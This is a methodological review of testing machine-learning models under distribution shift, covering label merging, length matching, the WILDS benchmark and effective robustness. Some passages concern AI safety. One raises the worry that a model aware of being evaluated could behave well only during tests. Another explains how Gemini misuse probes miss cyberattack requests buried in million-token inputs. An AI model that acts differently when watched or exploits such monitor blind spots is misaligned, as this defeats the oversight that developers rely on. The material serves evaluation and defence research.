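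*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) uses two datasets that both include downy mildew and powdery mildew. To test in each direction between the datasets, the researchers removed all other categories from the training dataset and retrained the detector with only these two labels. They required shared class names for a comparison but did not take them as evidence that the labels mean the same thing. For example, one team of annotators could mark each infected spot while another marks the whole affected area, and a detector trained on one team's labels would then lose points on the other's for marking leaves as it was trained to. The researchers ran no cross-dataset test for another of their tasks because no second public dataset in the benchmark had compatible labels.

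Different names for the same thing create the opposite problem. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tests detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture, on datasets with different label lists. A detector normally gets no credit for a correct box if the new dataset doesn't use the name it predicted. The researchers also scored detectors after converting each predicted name to the most similar label in the new dataset. This raised the score of a detector trained on COCO, a set of everyday photos, from 0.286 to 0.322 on Objects365, a similar collection. The COCO detector still scored only 0.030 on street scenes from Cityscapes after the conversion, so differences in naming explain little of its low score there.

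Two averages over the same list of classes may still cover different classes. *Time2General* (2026) compares driving videos from several datasets on 15 shared classes, such as road, car and traffic light. Some of these classes never appear in some datasets' test videos, and the researchers leave them out of those datasets' averages. Restricting the score to shared classes also limits the conclusion to those classes, and the shift may affect the discarded classes most.

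### Merging labels

Merging classes keeps inputs that would be discarded if the evaluation were restricted to fewer classes. *Time2General* combines trucks and buses into one class, which does little harm if nobody needs to tell them apart. Merging matters more when the combined classes were a large part of the task.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 300 tweets, 100 from each class:

| True label | Answered "negative" | Answered "neutral" | Answered "positive" |
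|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Neutral | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Positive | 5 | 15 | 80 |

Its three-class accuracy is 220/300, or 73.3%. A tester who wants to compare this with a two-class review dataset has several options:

| Change to the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Merge neutral with negative | 81.7% |
| Merge neutral with positive | 88.3% |
| Drop the neutral tweets but still allow the answer "neutral" | 80% |
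| Drop the neutral tweets and the answer "neutral" | 80% to 95% |

The last result depends on which labels the classifier would give the 30 positive and negative tweets that it called neutral. The classifier is the same in every row, yet its score could rise by 7 to 22 points. If it had scored 92% on the reviews, the drop could be as large as 12 points or disappear.

The two merged tests also measure different things, detecting praise in one and complaints in the other, and neither is quite the same as telling clearly positive reviews from clearly negative ones. Merging also unbalances the classes, since 200 of the 300 tweets now share a label. A classifier that always chose that label would score 67%, and the correction for chance with K = 2 would still give it 0.33.

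## What matching text length removes, leaves in and hides

Text length is easier to match than the number of classes because it doesn't require redefining the labels. How much matching it matters depends on how length affects scores.

### Adding filler to a fixed question

Long texts often get different scores from short ones, but they also differ in content. A padding experiment separates the effect of length from that of content by adding filler to a question without changing its answer, though the results depend heavily on the filler.

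Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked five small language models for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or a repeated sentence, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With filler made of similar statements about secret codes, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The drop came mainly from statements that gave a different code for the river. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate without such a statement and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one.

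Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, concluded that length by itself lowers performance. They placed filler between the information in a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but it solved far fewer of them. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but left the question in the same distant position. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, still fell by 21 points.

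Liu objects that masking creates long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 99% accurate with visible neutral filler but only 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. Masked filler is therefore a poor substitute for real length. But Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, neutral text lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Some kinds of padding clearly hurt reasoning, but whether ordinary text would do so at 30,000 tokens is still unknown.

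Adding irrelevant text changes the average accuracy of stronger models less. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, but these averages hid changes in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4's accuracy over repeated attempts fell by an average of 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and rose on some others. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a tester can't list the length-sensitive questions in advance and remove them.

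The same model can also react very differently to different filler. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 2 points lower with the invented words. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays before questions from the same set, and the model's score fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. It also wrote only about a third as much reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues ran the invented-word test at the model's lowest reasoning effort, so it had less reasoning to cut, which may explain part of the difference. Small additions can be harmless. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), adding irrelevant text to each item in a batch raised its length from about 136 to 326 tokens without substantially affecting performance.

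Outside such experiments, longer texts usually contain more, and the effect of the extra content can be mistaken for an effect of length. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) used logic problems in which input length and the number of proof steps were correlated at 0.97. A regression attributed most of the loss in accuracy to length (a coefficient of −1.48) and almost none to the number of steps (−0.15). The researchers then removed the correlation by asking for proofs of different depths from the same input, and the two effects became comparable (−0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth). Matching the original problems on length would not have revealed this, because problems of equal length also had nearly equal depth.

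### Equal numbers from every length bin

Differences in text length can account for much of an anomaly detector's apparent success without anyone noticing. An anomaly detector scores each text by how unusual it is, and a good one gives spam higher scores than ordinary messages. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several such scores on text messages. The spam was on average 2.34 times as long as the ordinary messages, so any score that rises with length will appear to detect it.

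To control for this, Saghir matched the two groups by length:

1. Pool the normal and anomalous texts and divide them by token count into bins, usually ten, with about the same number of texts in each.
2. In each bin, keep equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts. The rarer kind sets the number, and a random draw picks the texts of the other kind. Skip any bin that contains only one kind.
3. Compute the AUROC on all the remaining texts together, then average it over five random draws.

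An invented example with three bins shows what this does to 100 ordinary messages and 100 spam messages:

| Length | Ordinary | Spam | Kept of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 tokens | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 to 30 tokens | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Over 30 tokens | 10 | 70 | 10 |

A detector that only ranks messages by their bin has an AUROC of 0.87 on all 200 messages, but 0.5, exactly chance, on the 80 that remain after matching. Any skill a detector shows on the matched messages must therefore come from something other than differences between bins.

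Saghir applied the procedure to four scores, all based on the internal representations of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Input-D²H measures how widely the representations of a text's tokens spread out and how much they shift between layers. Input-TV measures how much a text's distance from normal texts fluctuates from layer to layer. CED-1C compares that distance with the distances of reference texts. The trajectory score, which is the main subject of the study, combines nine measurements of how representations change across layers and calculates how far a text lies from the normal average. The table gives each AUROC before and after matching:

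| Anomalous texts | Input-D²H | CED-1C | Input-TV | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Toxic chats | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

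(Jailbreak prompts try to make a chatbot break its rules.)

Matching text length took Input-D²H from the best of the four at detecting spam to the worst, barely better than chance. CED-1C still detected spam nearly as well as before, so its performance can't have come from length alone. Matching changed little for hate speech, where the two groups already had the same average length. This is a useful check, because a large change there would have meant that the procedure was doing something besides controlling length.

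After length matching, Input-TV improved on spam from near chance to 0.805. This can happen when a score is lower for longer texts but, at any given length, higher for spam. Because most spam is long, the two effects can cancel in the full data, so the signal appears only when messages of similar length are compared. Input-TV was one of the better spam detectors in that comparison, but a tester who saw only its raw result might have discarded it.

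### The texts that matching throws away

Matching also changes which texts the test covers, as with the long Amazon reviews in Miller and colleagues' test set. For the trajectory score, matching kept 91% of the valid hate-speech inputs, 65% of the toxic-chat inputs, 43% of the jailbreak inputs and only 30% of the spam inputs, which left 59 spam messages and 59 ordinary ones.

The 70% of messages that matching removes are mostly short ordinary messages and long spam, because spam tends to be longer. In the invented example, messages under 15 tokens make up 60% of the ordinary messages before matching and 12.5% afterwards. A phone's spam filter would have to handle all those short messages, but they have little effect on the matched score. Saghir therefore describes the comparison as a check on sensitivity to length and sample composition, not as a measurement of what length causes. Some of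 the fall from 0.919 to 0.530 could come from the change in which messages are included.

The smaller sample also makes results less certain. On a second, held-out set of jailbreak data, matching reduced 50 texts of each kind to 18. The trajectory score's AUROC there was 0.657, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.85, which includes chance.

Reweighting avoids discarding texts, but it can't avoid the underlying shortage. In the invented example, a tester could keep all 100 ordinary messages and weight them to have the same lengths as the spam. The ten long ones would each get a weight of 7 and the 60 short ones a weight of 0.083. A common formula for the effective sample size is

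(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives 100² / 511, or about 20. The 100 weighted messages carry roughly as much information as 20 unweighted ones, because the result depends mostly on ten of them.

### What remains after the lengths agree

Texts in the same bin can still differ somewhat in length, but this made little difference here. Using anywhere from five to 20 bins changed the trajectory score's AUROC by at most 0.021. A more serious problem is that the jailbreak prompts and the harmless prompts came from different collections. They may differ in topic, vocabulary or formatting even when their lengths match, so the trajectory score's matched AUROC of 0.850 could partly reflect the source of the prompts.

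Matching also didn't repair scores that ranked texts the wrong way round. On held-out hate speech of matched length, the trajectory score had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that hateful texts usually looked *less* unusual than normal ones. The nine measurements did contain useful information, since a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of them reached 0.644. Saghir traces the reversal to geometry. For any group of texts,

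average squared distance from the normal centre = squared distance of the group's own centre + the group's spread

The centre of the hateful texts was slightly farther from the normal centre than that of the normal texts (by 0.38 in squared distance), but their spread was smaller by 2.08. Most hateful texts therefore lay closer to the normal centre than a typical normal text did. A tester could easily have blamed this poor result on length, but the matched test rules out length as the main cause.

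### Crossing context with format

Research on evaluation awareness shows how much differences in format can matter even when text lengths match. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers worry that a model with this ability could behave well only during tests. To look for it, researchers often train a probe on the model's activations for benchmark questions and user requests. If the probe can separate the two, they take this as evidence that the model represents the difference between being tested and being used.

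Benchmark questions also look different from user requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, first addressed the difference in length. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and matched those in each bin with an equal number of user requests, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with closely matching lengths.

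The study then varied two things independently. One was context, meaning whether the prompt came from a test or from someone using a chatbot. The other was format, meaning a rigid template, such as a question with four lettered options, or free text. Crossing them gives four groups:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
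| Free text | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Users' opening requests to a chatbot |

The rewritten requests are the most revealing group. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned requests into multiple-choice or word problems, keeping their content and not mentioning a test. A probe that detects context should still label these rewritten requests as ordinary use.

Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and unaltered user requests, with their lengths matched. Another probe learned from all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations:

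| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, changing only the format of user requests raised the share from 0% to 94.5%. Changing the context while keeping the benchmark format raised it by only another 4.3 points. Among free-text prompts, context made no difference. Length matching had removed one shortcut, but the probe relied on another, prompt format, which separated the training groups almost perfectly.

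Formal language doesn't explain the result, because the probe labelled almost no requests as evaluations when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone but left them as free text. The stray answers that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added to its multiple-choice rewrites don't explain it either. The probe flagged only 55% to 70% of those rewrites before Devbunova removed the answers, so the extra text had made the effect of format look smaller.

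The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that a probe can stop relying on format when format is no longer useful in training. It is weaker evidence that the second probe detects evaluation. Devbunova tested that probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. It labelled every MuTual line as an evaluation, although an isolated opening line from a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the original pair of groups. Neither probe flagged any of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections built to test safety. If the second probe had learned a general notion of being tested, it should have flagged at least some of them.

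Devbunova used only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so other probes or larger models might give different results. The study shows that high probe accuracy on length-matched benchmark questions and user requests is poor evidence that a model is aware of evaluation, but it doesn't show that models lack this awareness.

More recent work matches the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests testing or use. This removes the difference in format, but 16 pairs cover few of the possible wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) wraps identical task text in several testing framings and several use framings, and finds that the ranking of the models changes with the framing. Adding more test questions therefore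 can't settle which model is most aware. It also finds that surface form largely predicts the labels in the data used to score these probes. Even a probe built to contain no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score.

### Misuse probes and inputs of a million tokens

Length was an unwanted difference between two groups in the work on spam and evaluation awareness, but the probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect misuse of its Gemini models had to keep working when length changed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Running such a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model already produces the activations.

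The training examples were short, and the short attacks used for testing had fewer than 10,000 tokens. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so a user can paste in whole code repositories. The team built long test inputs by combining requests with repositories. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

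| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe with long training inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
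| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages the scores it gives individual tokens and raises an alarm only if the average is high enough. Suppose tokens in a harmful request score +5, other tokens score −1 and the alarm threshold is 0. A 500-token request by itself averages +5. The same request among 899,500 tokens of code averages −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

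An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but this stops helping when there are too many other tokens. If each request token gets 100 times the weight of a code token, the request gets 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt that is half request and half code. If the same request is in a 900,000-token prompt and the rest is code, its share falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, but the 88% miss rate suggests that something similar happens in practice.

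The MultiMax probe avoids dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. It missed almost no long attacks, but it had the opposite problem. A longer input gives harmless text more chances to produce one high score. If each harmless token has an independent probability p of setting off the alarm, the probability of a false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

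If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the false alarm rate did rise with length, from 0.3% on short harmless inputs to 7.76% on long ones. A MultiMax variant with more learned patterns falsely flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

The rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so distant code can't dilute a harmful passage and a single odd token has less influence. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks despite training only on short inputs. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

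A test matched to the training inputs by length would have hidden nearly all of this, because it would have excluded inputs of 900,000 tokens and left something like the column for short attacks. In that column, the attention probe's miss rate is only 1.4 percentage points higher than the rolling probe's, and the linear probe looks slightly better than MultiMax. Counting only false alarms would have been just as misleading. The attention probe raised none on long harmless inputs because it raised hardly any alarms on long inputs of any kind.

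The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long attacks used different harmful requests from the short ones and surrounded them with code. Real attackers may also arrange long prompts differently. But somewhat harder requests are unlikely to explain a rise as large as 10% to 88%, and the probes that used maximums or short windows did well on the same long attacks.

### Whether length will vary in use

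Before matching, a tester should therefore ask whether length will vary when people use the system, and whether it will vary for the same reason as in the test data. User requests and benchmark questions can both be short or long. The difference in their median lengths came from Devbunova's choice of datasets, so a probe that relied on it would fail elsewhere, and matching was right. Miller and colleagues likewise fixed passage length in their SQuAD test sets because they wanted to study the effect of the text's source. But Gemini's users will send inputs far longer than those in training, so a test that leaves out such inputs doesn't measure how the system performs in use.

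Spam falls between these cases. If future spam is also longer than ordinary messages, a filter can reasonably use length as a clue. Saghir's raw AUROC of 0.919 for Input-D²H would then be a fair estimate of how well it ranks such messages, which is what a buyer of spam filters needs to know. The matched AUROC of 0.530 suggests that a simple word count might rank them about as well. This matched figure is the relevant one for judging a claim that the score detects strange content.

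Reporting results separately for each range of lengths is often the most informative choice. It keeps all the data, holds length roughly constant within each range and shows any change between ranges. A tester can also estimate performance on a particular mix of inputs by weighting each range's result by its share of that mix, as Miller and colleagues did with types of question.

If 5% of cyberattack requests were long and the rest short, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe would miss 13.9% of them overall and the rolling probe 8.3%. But attackers choose the length of their prompts, so the miss rate in the worst length range matters more than the average. Once attackers learn that long prompts get through, the share of long attacks could rise towards 100%, and the attention probe's miss rate would rise towards 88%.

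If the available data contain no long examples, the tester can make some by padding short ones, as the Gemini team did. The padding should resemble what users will send. In Liu's experiments, 32,000 tokens of neutral text had almost no effect on performance, while the same length of conflicting statements severely degraded it, so a test with the wrong padding could miss a serious weakness or show one that wouldn't arise in real use.

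## The WILDS benchmark and what to compare a shifted score with

Matching and padding both change the shifted data. A tester can instead leave the data unchanged and choose a better score to compare the shifted score with. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) sets out the options and presents a benchmark of ten datasets from real uses of machine learning, such as finding tumours and counting wheat.

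Each WILDS dataset contains several domains, such as hospitals, countries or reviewers. In most of the datasets, the model trains on some domains and is tested on others. The domains in a dataset have the same labels and input format, so there is less to match. But one domain can still be harder than another. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out where the plants grow close together. If a model trained on European fields does worse on North American ones, the change of continent may be the cause, or the North American photos may be difficult for any model.

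### One shifted score and five drops

Suppose a wheat detector trained on European photos scores 80% on other European photos and 60% on North American ones. The tester trains two more detectors on the same number of photos. One learns only from North American photos and scores 65% on North America. The other learns from a mixture, four-fifths European, and scores 78% on Europe and 63% on North America, or 75% on a test set with the same mixture. Koh and colleagues describe five comparisons, and in this invented example each gives a different drop:

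| Comparison | Baseline | Compared with | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train: European detector on Europe | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Random split: mixed detector on the mixture | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Average: mixed detector on the mixture | 75% | 63%, its score on the worse region | 12 points |
| Test-to-test: North American detector on North America | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Mixed-to-test: mixed detector on North America | 63% | 60% | 3 points |

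The first row is the usual performance drop, which combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the test sets. The North American detector drops 20 points, but it reaches only 65% even when trained on local photos, so 15 of those points come from harder photos and 5 from the shift. If it had reached 90% with local training, the shift would have accounted for 30 points, and the usual drop would have understated its effect.

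Mixed-to-test also keeps the test photos fixed and needs fewer labelled photos from the new region. But one detector has to fit both regions, which can lower the baseline and make the shift look less harmful. The average comparison instead measures how much worse a model trained on all groups does on its worst group than on average.

Koh and colleagues didn't use test-to-test for any of the ten datasets, because the test domains had too few labelled examples. They used mixed-to-test where they could. For photos from 323 wildlife cameras and code from 8,421 repositories, they used train-to-train instead. Because these datasets have so many domains, split at random between training and test, the two sets of domains should be about equally hard.

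### What the WILDS drops contain

These are four of the ten published results:

| Dataset and task | Shift | Comparison | Baseline | Shifted score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, finding tumours | New hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| GlobalWheat, finding wheat heads | New countries | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments, finding toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
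| Amazon, predicting star ratings | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

Ranking the datasets by these drops would be a mistake because the baselines differ in kind. Amazon would show a drop even if the model were equally accurate for all reviewers. If each reviewer had 50 test reviews and the model's true accuracy were 72% for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 64%.

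Some of the 36-point gap on CivilComments could also come from differences in difficulty between groups. But Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, raised the score from 56.0 to 70.0 on the same comments, so at least 14 of the 36 points can't be due to comments that no model could classify.

Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue. The model was trained on slides from three Dutch hospitals and tested on patches from a different hospital. The baseline accuracy of 93.2% is inflated because the held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches and could overlap them. To check whether the test hospital's patches were harder in themselves, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

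That is good evidence that the shift caused much of the drop, though the 12-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 7 points because accuracy varied so much between training runs. The remaining 10 points could be due to harder patches, the generous baseline or the small amount of new training data.

The size of the drop also depended on the hospital. Koh and colleagues tested on the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive, where accuracy fell by 23 points. At a fourth hospital, which they used to decide when to stop training, accuracy fell by 8 points, to 84.9%.

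### When training on the target changes the conclusion

The clearest real examples come from datasets that Koh and colleagues studied but left out of the benchmark. One task was to predict where two proteins, MAX and JUND, attach to DNA in different types of cell. The scores are average precision, which suits tasks where positives are rare:

| Test | Train-to-train baseline | Test-to-test baseline | Shifted score | Usual drop | Drop from test-to-test |
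|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX in liver cells | 68.3 | 57.6 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| JUND, average over six cell types | 54.1 | 62.4 | 42.9 | 11.2 | 19.5 |

With the better baseline, the usual drop shrinks by nearly half for MAX, probably because the liver data are noisier. For JUND the drop grows, because a model trained on several cell types at once fitted none of them well, which made the train-to-train baseline too low.

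A shift can also do harm without a visible drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews of books, films, kitchen goods and electronics. It scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, so the shift seemed harmless. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing. Clothing reviews are easier to rate, which hid a loss of almost 8 points.

In another dataset, the large differences between groups had little to do with shift. The dataset records New York police stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon, and the task was to predict who had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians whom the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians barely changed the figure for them, which was then 13.1%. Koh and colleagues, who oppose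 the policy behind these stops, suggest that biased policing made the data noisier for some groups. These percentages also depend on how common weapons are, and the Black people whom police stopped were a fifth as likely to have one as the white people.

A model trained on the target may still score low because the labels are wrong, the inputs lack the necessary information or the model is too weak. This control separates the effect of the shift from such causes, but a human baseline like the one for the SQuAD test sets is still useful for identifying them.

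### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. They say so openly and report several realistic shifts that failed this test:

- **Driving photos.** A model that listed the kinds of object in a photo scored 87.9% in New York, where it had trained, and 86.9% in California. Another scored 87.1% on a mixture of day and night photos and 89.7% on photos taken outside daytime.
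- **Later Amazon reviews.** A model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on later years than a model trained on those years.
- **Later Yelp reviews.** The same comparison gave a largest drop of about 3 points.

Standard models do much worse under the shift in all ten WILDS datasets because Koh and colleagues only included datasets where they did. The benchmark therefore isn't evidence that most real shifts cause large failures. Estimating how common failures are would require a list of shifts drawn up before testing any model on them. The rejected datasets aren't a fair sample either, since Koh and colleagues looked in fields where people already worried about shift. Whether a shift lowers scores also depends on the task. Other researchers found that night-time driving photos did lower scores when models had to outline objects or draw boxes around them.

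Yuan and colleagues' case for using hard datasets to develop more robust models also applies to WILDS, which has an extra safeguard against wrong labels where it uses mixed-to-test. If a shifted dataset had many wrong labels, a model trained partly on that data would also score badly on it, so the measured drop would stay small and the dataset would not qualify.

### Accuracy above the trend line

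A tester comparing several models can also ask whether the shifted scores add anything to the in-distribution ones. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a model's score on the original test set almost determined its score on the new one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore argue that a robustness measure should control for ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model starts 10 points ahead but is only 1 point better on the shifted data.

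Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy that a model has on shifted data beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β is a trend line through the scores of ordinary models. A classifier that scores 80% on the old ImageNet images should score 68.6% on the new ones, according to the straight line from the ImageNet rebuild. If it scored 71% on the new images instead, its effective robustness would be 2.4 points. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a logit scale, which, like the probit scale, stretches out differences near 100%.

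Dividing the shifted score by the in-distribution score is simpler than measuring distance from the trend line, but the two methods can rank models with different in-distribution accuracies in opposite orders. On the same ImageNet line, a 70% classifier should score 57.5% on the shifted data, a ratio of 0.82. An 80% classifier that scored 67% would have a better ratio, 0.84, despite being 1.6 points below the line. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports effective robustness as a ratio and checks it against the trend-line version. In that study, some models' shifted accuracy rose during training, but more slowly than the trend predicted.

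Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including altered images, such as blurred ones, and unaltered photos from new sources. Most methods for making classifiers robust gave no effective robustness on the unaltered photos, and success on altered images predicted it only weakly at best. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains on new sources were small, such as 1.5 points for models trained on a billion Instagram images. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

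A model can also be above the line and be a poor choice. In a test on neighbouring video frames, some networks trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary networks they derived from. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy on shifted data relative robustness, and they recommend requiring both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

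The trend bent on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and above that level scores rose steeply. The bend fell at ResNet-50's accuracy because the photos were chosen by that model's failures.

### Subgroups on which better models do worse

The upward trend also holds beyond ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* found strong correlations on satellite images and wildlife photos from WILDS. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength. It found that larger models lost less accuracy, but that the number of parameters no longer explained this advantage after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

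Some researchers took such results as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if one hospital treats most of the sick patients, a model can predict illness from the look of that hospital's scans, but this won't work at another hospital. Models that exploit such a link should do better in-distribution and worse on shifted data, so the trend line should slope downwards.

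Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that an upward trend can hide this pattern in part of the data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record which shifted examples each one gets right.
2. Search for a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.
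3. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the trend, and the largest subsets that met this standard varied enormously:

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
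| Terra Incognita, wildlife photos | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Random subsets still showed the upward trend. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal.

The trend can reverse on three-quarters of the images and still be positive overall, because a correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, not how far they move. Suppose a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 20 points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by 3.8 points. It would still be the right choice for most purposes, though perhaps not for the patients it serves worse. In the X-ray data, Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with better overall performance did worse on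 patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

These results call for caution, partly because it is not surprising that a search for reversals found some. Checking them on separate models guards against flukes in particular models, but not against wrong labels. A better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and be marked wrong, so wrong labels also produce a downward trend. They could plausibly account for much of a subset as small as the 250 sketches, but are a less likely explanation for 55,000 X-rays.

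Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that a benchmark meant to reveal reliance on spurious correlations should not show a strong upward trend, and that most of the popular ones do. The requirement is reasonable for that purpose, but benchmarks chosen by their trend, like those chosen by their drop, no longer indicate how often the problem arises.

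The two sides disagree less than it seems. The strong trend describes average accuracy on a whole test set, while the hidden reversals occur within parts of it. The trend also doesn't hold for every average, as the V-shaped pattern in BOSS's sentence-pair data shows. A shifted test is most informative when the tester reports results by subgroup, or when a model was trained in an unusual way and might depart from the trend.

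### The cost in labels and models

Both approaches need a lot of labelled data. A fair test-to-test comparison needs as many labelled training examples from the target as the original model had from its own domains. Camelyon17 has 302,436 training patches, but the test hospital supplies only 85,054 in total, and some of those must be kept for testing.

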